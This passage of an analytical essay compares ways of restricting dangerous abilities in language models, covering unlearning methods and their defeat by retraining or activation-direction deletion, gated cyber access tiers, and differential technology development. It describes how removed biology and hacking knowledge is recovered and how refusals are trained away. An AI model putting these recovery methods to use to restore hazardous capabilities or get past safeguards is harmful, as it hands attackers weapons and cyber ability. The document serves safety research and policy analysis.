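Retraining can still reverse the older kind of method. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common output-based method, on Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology questions. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 26%. Three passes of retraining raised it to 51%, and with 60 retraining examples it reached 63%. Li and colleagues had measured 63.7% for the same model before any unlearning, so the 60 examples seem to have reversed nearly all of the unlearning. The model may have learned some answers from the examples, since they came from the forget set, but 60 is very few for learning a subject.

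The paper's own method, BECON, is meant to leave the model with weights from which further training makes slow progress. When BECON was added to NPO, accuracy after training on the same 60 examples was only 36%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker with an open model would use more than 60 examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models withstood 305 million tokens of retraining.

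*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to a newer method, MCU, and corrects for a flaw in many comparisons. A model that forgot less to begin with has less to recover, so a small rise in its score after retraining can make weak unlearning look robust. The researchers therefore saved copies of the model at every stage of unlearning, ran the retraining attack on each, and compared copies that had forgotten the same amount. Adding MCU still led to lower accuracy after the attack, but that doesn't show that the facts were erased.

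According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026), retraining can bring back unlearned knowledge because unlearned models come to rely on "spurious suppressors", parts of the network that hold back an answer without affecting the knowledge behind it. The paper's method prevents training from activating neurons that are normally quiet on the subject, which should force it to change the neurons that store the knowledge. The method beat earlier ones in the paper's retraining tests.

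A different kind of attack needs no retraining. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an experiment that deletes a single direction from a model's activations as it runs. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose substantially for RMU and a newer variant of it, as one would expect of a method that pushes activations in one direction. NPO does not work that way, but it still regained 64% of the accuracy it had lost. Deleting random directions had no significant effect. The experiment confirmed no recovery for gradient difference or one variant of NPO, though a failed attempt at recovery is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

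Newer unlearning methods have made hidden knowledge harder to reach, and some may erase part of it. But these results mostly show that a method resists a fixed attack better than older methods do. A stricter test is to compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the material. Two lines of research have made that comparison, and neither tries to repair the original weights.

### Copying the outputs and leaving the knowledge behind

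Lee and colleagues showed that a bilingual model trained to behave exactly like an English-only one still relearned Korean quickly, while a randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs did not. They therefore proposed that if hidden knowledge survives in a model's weights but does not show in its outputs, a developer can train a new model on those outputs and discard the old weights.

The researchers first unlearned a model in the usual way, then distilled it by training a new model with random weights on its predictions. The unlearned teacher's predictions on English text are informative, so the student learns English, but its predictions on Korean text are spread almost evenly over all tokens, so the student learns nothing about Korean from them. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered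 data.

How well the student unlearns is limited by how well its teacher did. In a second experiment, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The maximum-entropy method produced a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

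Training a student from scratch costs nearly as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which only partly resets the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove, and $\beta$ sets how much noise to add. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and a little noise is added. With both at 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely. The damaged model then trains on the outputs of the undamaged one, its teacher, until it has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

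A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge and makes the repair longer, so a developer can choose between more resistance and less computation. At the strongest setting, models of 100 million parameters resisted relearning as well as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computation to produce. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

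The saving is relative to training a second time. A developer that filtered its data before the first training run would pay for one run, while one that used UNDO afterwards would pay for the original run plus another 60–80% of its cost. UNDO makes most sense when the model already exists or when the developer was going to distil it anyway. Many companies distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

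Results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and attacked it in seven ways. The treated model relearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than models with unlearning alone. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

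A longer repair would probably help with general ability, but it might not solve a second problem. Dangerous biology is much harder to separate from the rest of biology than Korean is from English or multiplication is from addition. A teacher that still explains ordinary virology well passes that knowledge on to its student. The two experiments with the strongest results did not face this overlap.

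### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

The other approach has to start before pretraining, when the developer decides which part of the network will store a subject. Deleting that part's weights later removes the model's knowledge of the subject.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing the updates made after each batch of text. Normally, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. In gradient routing, the developer sets some gradients to zero depending on what the text is about, so that the model learns from that text only in the chosen parts of the network.

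The version for removing knowledge has three steps. The first, *expand*, adds extra neurons to certain layers of the model. The second, *route*, controls pretraining so that the unwanted text mostly changes those neurons. The third, *ablate*, deletes the extra neurons and then briefly trains the model on retained text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. As an attack, they retrained each model on 64 of these stories. When they had labelled every story in the forget set, the model trained on filtered data resisted the attack best. When they had labelled only some, the model trained with gradient routing resisted better than the filtered one but performed worse on stories outside the forget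 set.

Both methods used the same incomplete labels, but they handle unlabelled forest stories differently. A filter lets them all through, and the model learns from them like any others. With routing, the extra neurons have already learned about forests from the labelled stories. When the model trains on an unlabelled story, these neurons are active and predict much of it correctly, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the activations, and related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" ended up there too.

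They then trained a model of 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the model's performance on all text. After a short repair and retraining on two documents about hazardous biology, its loss on that subject was 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. The knowledge was evidently concentrated to some extent in the deleted neurons. But retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, and they did not compare the model with a filtered one at this size.

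### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the idea in December 2025 as selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups, leaving anything doubtful unlabelled:

| Text | While the model makes its predictions | When the algorithm updates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model takes part | Only the reserved weights change |
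| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | The whole model takes part | All weights can change |

The middle row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them at the end does less damage. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, which also disrupts learning in earlier layers. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then discards those for weights that should not change.

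To measure how well this copes with bad labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, equivalent to a leak of about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter would, by definition, have let all of that text through. The leaked share also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though the range is very small.

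The more realistic test used the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, SGTM reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 other neurons. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to the level of an unrestricted model took 92 million tokens of biology text. That is seven times as much as RMU required and the same amount as the stricter of the two filters, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

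SGTM damaged those neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues measure each loss by how much less training computation an ordinary model would need to match the restricted one. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, the figure was 67% for the strict filter, 38% for SGTM and 7% for the filter that removed only biology. On general subjects such as history and culture, the loss from SGTM was about 5%. The filtered models did slightly better there than an unrestricted model, because more general text replaced the removed material in their training data.

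A developer with accurate labels therefore has little reason to choose SGTM over filtering, unless it also wants to keep a version with the knowledge intact for vetted users. When labels are poor, as they usually are at pretraining scale, SGTM might be worth the extra computation. Models the size of those in the Wikipedia experiment are too weak to answer WMDP questions, so the evidence at that size covers only how well they predict text. GRAM, the method with removable modules, belongs to the same family and is its largest test so far, at 5 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, won't help when the prompt supplies the missing facts.

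Neither method works on a model already trained in the ordinary way. Despite their names, both are closer to data exclusion than to unlearning, because the knowledge goes into weights that the developer planned from the start to delete, and the reduced model does not include them.

### Unlearning in deployed models

It is unclear whether any company has used unlearning on a publicly available frontier model. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as examples of pretraining data filtering, but they name no developer that has applied unlearning to a released model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot describe the restrictions on Fable 5, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro as classifiers, refusal training, filtered text or omitted tasks. Anthropic's statement about reducing the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training comes closest to describing unlearning,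 but it does not name a method.

Companies have understandable reasons to hesitate over unlearning. For a hosted model, a classifier is easier to revise than an unlearning edit, which also tends to damage neighbouring subjects such as virology. For an open-weight model, a small amount of retraining can reverse ordinary unlearning. UNDO might resist retraining better, but nobody has published a test of it on a model of frontier size, where even repairing the model afterwards would take a large share of the compute used for pretraining.

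## Which restriction is of which kind

What kind of restriction unlearning is depends on what the weights still contain, as it does for filters and classifiers. For each restriction covered so far, the capability is gated, reduced or largely absent, or the developer has not published enough to tell. "Reduced" means that the weights hold less of the capability than they otherwise would, but still a good deal. The comparison also includes two OpenAI restrictions, one on hacking and one on recognising faces.

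### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI lets approved security workers use more of its models' cyber abilities than the public can. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for these workers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. In its first example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The public GPT-5.5 refused, or a safeguard flagged the chat. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built that attack too and tested it on a local server. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly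 to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often versions of GPT-5.6 complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The public version, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. OpenAI removes the system-level safeguards around the model for users in the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, but this raised the figure only to 2.0%. Refusal training evidently stopped most of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further from Sol and offers in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

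Part of that jump may reflect new skill, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build exploits. But with Blue access, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns and on an internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. So Sol's weights already contained the ability to write exploits, and OpenAI restricted access to it. GPT-5.6-Cyber customers get different weights from the public, whereas Mythos 5 customers get the same ones.

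A setting controls how readily OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse requests. According to OpenAI's help page, organisations approved for Daybreak Red get fewer refusals from these models, but only when they switch Daybreak on for a request. Choosing Daybreak Red in an API request does not switch the customer to another model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make it refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as high risk.

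The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

### GPT-4 and faces in photographs

OpenAI trained GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to refuse to say who was in a photograph or whether two photographs showed the same person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (September 2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of identification requests and that OpenAI could "steer its accuracy rate to 0%".

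The card describes its accuracy tests as a choice among five answers, so a model that guessed would be right about 20% of the time. An accuracy of 0% therefore points to refusal rather than an inability to recognise people. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because it had seen many pictures of them in training. It could not recognise people with few images online.

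The refusal therefore gated the model's ability to name famous people. The model could not have named most strangers even without the refusal, although it might have been able to match two photographs of the same stranger.

Blind users had tested the model through Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings, and many wanted to know more about the people around them. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to find a way to let blind users identify people while dealing with concerns about privacy and bias.

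It is unclear whether the 2023 rule still applies. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model handles forbidden requests that combine text and images, but gives no rule on identifying people.

### The cases compared

| What the developer restricted | Stage | What the developer said | What the evidence shows about the weights | Who could restore the ability, and at what cost |
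|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2: cyber and biology | Classifiers, while the model runs | Same underlying model as Mythos | Gated. Mythos 5 fully exploited over half of 41 browser flaws | Anthropic, at once, by changing a customer's access; anyone who stole the weights |
| Claude Fable 5, first version: building frontier models | Silent weakening, while the model runs | Fable would help less effectively | Gated. Anthropic used the same weights in its own research | Anthropic, by switching off the weakening |
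| GPT-5.6 Sol: advanced cyber requests | Refusal training and classifiers | The model refuses some highly dual-use requests | Gated. It writes browser exploits in tests | OpenAI, by further training, at an unpublished cost |
| GPT-4V: identifying people | Refusal training | Over 98% refusals, 0% accuracy | Gated for famous people | OpenAI, by training the refusals away |
| Claude Opus 4: weapons-related text | Pretraining, if at all | "Several data cleaning and filtering methods" | Not determinable | Unknown |
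| Anthropic's experimental model: weapons-related text | Pretraining | Harmful knowledge fell, with no significant loss elsewhere | Reduced. The filter removed a third of the above-chance score | Untested |
| Claude Opus 4.7: cyber | Unspecified point in training | Tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities | Not determinable for the reduction; the rest is gated | Anthropic can lift the gate; the cost of undoing any reduction is unknown |
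| Claude Opus 5: cyber | Reinforcement learning, then classifiers | "Did not deliberately train" on cyber tasks | Gated for the skill it has (99 full exploits in 410 runs); not determinable for the effect of the omission | Anthropic can lift the gate; further skill would take practice tasks and a lot of computation |
| gpt-oss: biology | Pretraining, then refusal training | Filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Gated by refusals; not determinable for the filter, which had no visible effect | Anyone with the weights can train away the refusals; the cost of restoring filtered facts is unknown |
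| Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Removed security data | Reduced, unless the gap is chance (81.0% against 90.5%) | Anyone who can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters; further cost unpublished |
| *Deep Ignorance* research models: dual-use biology | Pretraining | Filtering resists retraining | Largely absent. Near chance when the test hides the other options | Anyone with suitable text, but the models withstood 305 million tokens of it |
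| ESM3-open: viral proteins | Pretraining | Removed viral and toxin-related sequences | Largely absent for ranking mutations (0.17 against 0.28); slightly reduced for structure (0.56 against 0.60) | Anyone who trains it on public viral sequences; cost unpublished |
| Evo 2: viruses of humans, animals and plants | Pretraining | "Would not return productive answers" | Probably largely absent at release. Arc calls its output for such viral proteins "effectively random" | Anyone who trains it on public viral genomes |
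| Research models after RMU: biology and other facts | After training | "Perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" | Gated, in effect. Retraining brought back at least 88% of accuracy | Anyone with the weights and a few hundred questions |
| GRAM research models: four dual-use subjects | Pretraining, then deletion of a module | Works about as well as filtering | Largely absent from copies without the module | The developer, by supplying a copy with the module; others by retraining |

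### Facts, skills and what the remaining data teach

The table suggests that removal works better for specific facts than for skills that come from general ability. The strongest cases of missing capability involve biology knowledge that a developer could locate in particular documents or sequences. Two companies left cyber material out of later training, and both still ended up with models that were good at writing exploits.

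Anthropic's experimental filter and the biology filtering for gpt-oss don't fit this pattern well, since both targeted facts but had little effect. Both left a lot of related text in the training data, so the models could probably still learn many of the facts. A fact is easy to remove only if the developer can find nearly all the text a model could learn it from.

Some skills can also be removed. Lee and colleagues produced small models that had largely lost Korean, or multiplication and division. Learning English does not teach a model Korean, and in models that small, learning addition does not seem to teach multiplication. But a model trained on ordinary programming learns much of what it needs to attack software. Whether an ability can be removed therefore seems to depend more on how much of it the remaining training data teach than on whether it is a skill.

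Timing may also explain part of the difference. The developers in the table excluded biology data before or during pretraining, but the known exclusions of cyber data came later, when the models had probably already been trained on a lot of text about computer security. None of the cases is a large language model pretrained without security text, so we don't know how well early exclusion would work for hacking.

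The stage is probably not the whole explanation. In ESM3-open, the same filter, applied at the same stage, harmed the ranking of viral mutations much more than the prediction of viral structures, which a model can partly learn from other proteins.

### Products that combine both kinds

Many released language models use both gates and data exclusion, but not always for the same ability. OpenAI filters GPT-6 Astra's training data partly to reduce personal information, while refusals and classifiers restrict the model's cyber ability. The filter would not help if somebody got past the cyber safeguards.

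gpt-oss and Opus 5 combine the two for one ability, and in such cases the gate seems to do most of the work. gpt-oss did well on questions about biological threats once OpenAI had trained its refusals away. In Anthropic's tests, safeguards blocked nearly all the cyber ability that Opus 4.8 had gained without training on cyber tasks.

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are the clearest exceptions, since their developers relied on excluding training data and the models don't refuse requests. Fable 5 may be an exception in the other direction, since Anthropic has described its cyber gates in detail but has not said that it left cyber material out of training. It therefore makes more sense to classify each ability separately than to label a whole model "filtered" or "restricted".

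### What developers' wording describes

When a model replies that it can't do something, it may be refusing. OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a tool to bypass Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. Sol replied that it couldn't provide such code, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol, offered a method. Conversely, Arc's phrase about Evo 2, "would not return productive answers", sounds like a refusal but describes missing knowledge.

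"Limited" often refers to access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities would be "more limited". Those capabilities were still the strongest of any model the company had broadly released.

OpenAI's description of GPT-5.4-Cyber is harder to interpret. 9to5Mac quotes the company as saying that the model has "fewer capability restrictions" and that OpenAI fine-tuned it for additional cyber capabilities. OpenAI also said it had lowered the model's "refusal boundary". "Fewer capability restrictions" could refer to either change, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from new skill and how much from fewer refusals.

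Whether a capability was "reduced" depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower with the data removal than without it, but still far higher than Kimi K3. A headline that Moonshot cut the model's hacking skills is accurate only for the first comparison. Anthropic's statement that it tried to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities describes an aim, not a result. On OpenAI's help page, "reduced refusals" means the user gets more of the model's ability.

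A model that was "not trained on" certain material may still learn related skills from the rest of its training. Opus 5 learned enough this way to write browser exploits.

### What developers would need to publish

An outsider could classify most restrictions if the developer published the following:

- What it excluded and when. This should include the subject, the share of documents or tasks removed, the rule for doubtful cases, and whether the model had already trained on similar material.
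- A comparison with an otherwise identical model without the restriction, on a test large enough to separate a real difference from chance. It should also report scores on neighbouring harmless subjects.
- Helpful-only scores, with a list of the safeguards that were off. "Without safeguards" is too vague, because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced cyber requests after OpenAI had removed the system-level ones. A specialised version such as GPT-5.6-Cyber is not a perfect substitute, since its extra training may have added skill.
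- The cost of restoring the ability. The developer should retrain the restricted model on the excluded material and report the recovered share at several budgets, alongside a model that never saw the material.

None of the released models in the table comes with all of this. EvolutionaryScale came closest with ESM3-open, where the main gap is how much effort it would take to restore what was removed. Moonshot also compared two versions of its model, but on a test that may have been too small. OpenAI and Anthropic published scores for gpt-oss and Opus 5 with safeguards removed, but no comparison with an otherwise identical unrestricted model.

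The comparison model is the most expensive part. To test a pretraining filter properly, a developer has to pretrain twice, which is hard to justify for a frontier model. A smaller pair trained on the same filtered and unfiltered data would still be useful, although the result might not hold at full size. If the material is left out of training after pretraining, both versions can start from the same pretrained model, so the comparison costs much less.

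Full disclosure could also help attackers, because they could use a list of removed documents to choose what to read or train on. A developer could publish categories and totals instead, and let a body such as the UK AI Security Institute run the retraining test in private. Li and colleagues did something similar with the WMDP questions that were too sensitive to publish.

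## What the difference means for differential development

Gating and removal differ in who gets a dangerous ability and when, and differential development is about that timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

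### Why the order matters

The proposal can help even if nobody can permanently prevent a technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that the order of arrival would matter even if every possible technology were certain to exist eventually. Ideally, protection should come before the threat. If it can't, a shorter gap is still better, because other countermeasures, or luck, may be enough to get through it. For example, Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

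*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. It recommends considering a whole portfolio of technologies and advancing the defensive, safety and substitute ones first. A vaccine is a defensive technology. A safety technology makes another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant, and a substitute replaces the risky technology. Under this scheme, Fable 5's classifiers would count as a safety technology, and a filtered model as a substitute for an unfiltered one.

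Differential development only works if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is more doubtful about prediction, because well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is offensive or defensive. For example, many analysts argued that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely, even though a missile shield looks defensive.

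Language models make this problem worse because the protective and harmful uses of a dual-use ability rely on the same ability, so a developer can't speed up one and slow the other. The developer can still influence who gets the ability first. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that advances that help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. Gating applies a similar rule to customers, and the developer decides which of them are responsible.

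### The case for gating

Vetted defenders can start using a gated ability on the day the model is ready, while everyone else waits. Project Glasswing gave the maintainers of critical software this kind of head start. Bostrom describes a similar opportunity with a hypothetical dangerous biotechnology that only specialists in certain laboratories could use at first. Screening those specialists could reduce the risk for a few years, leaving time to put other countermeasures in place before the technology became easy to use.

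He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everybody could buy a synthesis machine. A hosted language model is similar, because customers send requests and the developer keeps the weights.

Past attempts to control technology offer some support for this arrangement. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop and easy to spread. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but algorithms and code crossed borders too easily. A hosted frontier model needs a lot of hardware, and one company controls access to it, though many people want its capabilities. Published weights are much more like encryption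 software because they are easy to spread.

A developer can also adjust a gate after seeing how people use the model. Nielsen recommends regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work reduces risk, with independent judgements from varied sources, and a gate is easy to change in response. Anthropic took less than three months to decide that Fable users could search source code for vulnerabilities. A developer that filters pretraining data has to choose what to exclude before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and changing that choice requires more training.

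The gate is still useful even though some customers will get past it. Nielsen similarly compares bans on technology to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

### Theft and orders

Someone who steals the weights gets every ability in them, including those that only vetted customers could use. A more capable gated model is also more worth stealing. Still, theft at first gives those abilities to one group, whereas publishing the weights gives them to everyone. That group would also need a lot of hardware to run a frontier model.

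Even without a theft, a company might loosen its restrictions because a competitor has released a similar model with fewer, or a government might order the company to give an agency unrestricted access. Government orders can also reduce access, as the export controls of June 2026 did when they cut off the Glasswing partners along with everyone else. If the ability is absent from the weights, changing the access rules can't release it.

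### The developer's own use

With a refusal policy, the developer can keep using abilities it withholds from others. This matters most for AI research abilities, which can help the company build its next model. Anthropic restricted how much Fable 5 would help outsiders build frontier models, while its own staff used the same weights for that work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how valuable such help has become. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.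 If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but that METR found no bottleneck to further progress.

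METR measured the total benefit of AI assistance. Most of that assistance may also be available to outsiders, because Anthropic expected its original safeguard on frontier AI development to affect very little traffic, and rivals have their own models. The assessment shows that a developer can gain a lot from using its models internally, but it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's gain comes from abilities that others can't use.

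The effect on differential development depends on whether the company uses the extra speed for security work, which would bring protections sooner, or for capabilities work, which would bring new dangers sooner. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Without those figures, METR's result is compatible with either effect.

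Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This is a differential-development argument too, and it may be right. But the company then controls both the restricted ability and much of the evidence about how it uses that ability.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

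### The case for removal

Removing a capability still offers protection if the weights are stolen or published, which would defeat a refusal policy. Whoever obtains the weights gets a model that lacks the ability. They can still train it back in, but the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted this well. Even a temporary obstacle can be worthwhile. Bostrom thinks a short delay can help when a harmful technology is bound to arrive eventually.

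The most direct drawback of removing a dual-use capability is that defenders, such as vaccine researchers, lose it too. Removal therefore slows protective technology along with dangerous technology, whereas Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technology and speeding up protective technology.

General progress may also bring back a removed ability. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which are dangerous. He adds that it would be more realistic to imagine some of the balls joined by elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others. Judging by Opus 5's exploits, programming and hacking seem to be connected in this way. A developer that wants to keep hacking out of its models might have to remove more from each new one, and eventually remove some ordinary programming ability too.

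Removing dangerous material can also remove useful science. Anthropic had this concern when it decided against broad filtering of biology and chemistry. Removal is most attractive for knowledge that has hardly any protective use and appears in texts that are easy to identify, because the loss is smallest there.

When one developer removes a capability from its model, other developers can still release models that have it. Bostrom calls censorship at best a stopgap, because somebody else can rediscover the information. Similarly, after Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers could still use DeepSeek's comparable open model.

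### A timeline with invented numbers

Suppose that in month 0 a developer finishes a model that can find and exploit a new class of software flaws. Its rivals are six months behind, and in month 6 one of them publishes an equally capable model with no restrictions. Defenders who have this capability need four months to find the flaws, write patches and get people to install them. The numbers are invented.

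The world is exposed while attackers have the ability and defenders have not finished patching. If defenders get the ability in month $t_d$, attackers get it in month $t_a$, and patching takes $D$ months, the length of the exposure is

$$E = \max(0,\; t_d + D - t_a)$$

The developer can release the model to everyone immediately, gate the ability, or remove it. The table includes one gate that fails after three months, perhaps because of a theft, and another that holds for six months.

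| Developer's choice | Defenders get the ability | Attackers get the ability | Patching finished | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 |
| Gate that holds for three months | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 |
| Gate that holds for six months | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 4 | 0 |
| Removal | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 |

The six-month gate does best because defenders finish two months before attackers begin. Removal leads to the same four months of exposure as immediate release, but half a year later. The delay has some value, since other protections may improve in the meantime, but here the defenders don't use it.

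The result for gating depends mainly on whether both the gate and the lead over rivals last longer than patching takes. A ten-year gate would do no better than the six-month one, because the rival's model arrives in month 6. If patching took nine months, the six-month gate would leave three months of exposure, compared with nine months under immediate release or removal.

How well removal works depends on how much defenders can do without the dangerous ability. The table assumes they can do nothing. If they can instead work at half speed with older tools, they will have done three months' worth of patching by month 6, which leaves one month of exposure, the same as with the three-month gate. At two thirds of full speed, they finish just as the rival's model appears, and removal does as well as the six-month gate.

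This probably varies by subject. To find an obscure software flaw before an attacker does, defenders may need a model nearly as skilled as the attacker's. But protective gear and better diagnostics would help against many diseases, and researchers can work on them without a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. Biological defences can also take much longer to build than a six-month lead would allow, sometimes years. Both points make removal more attractive in biology than in cybersecurity, although removal by a single developer only delays access until a rival releases a model with the same capability.

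The six-month lag is realistic, at least for open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. With a four-month lag, even a perfect gate would give the defenders in this example only just enough time.

AI-assisted research could lengthen or shorten the lag. If it speeds up the leading developer more than its rivals, defenders get a longer head start. But if it speeds up everyone, the next dangerous ability may arrive before people have installed the patches for the last one. Models could write the patches faster, but hospitals and power companies would still have to test them before installing them.

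Counting months also treats all exposure as equal. In the three-month case, one criminal group or foreign agency might have a stolen copy for a month, while immediate release would give anyone who wanted it the ability for four months. Immediate release could therefore do much more than four times as much harm. But a capable state might do more damage with one month of exclusive access than thousands of amateurs could in four.

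### Copying a model through its gate

A gate may also affect how quickly rivals catch up, which the timeline treats as fixed. When a rival distills a model, the student learns only from the answers its teacher gives. If a classifier blocks requests about writing exploits, the student never trains on answers to them. It may then be good at programming but poor at writing exploits, whereas a rival that stole the teacher's weights would get both abilities.

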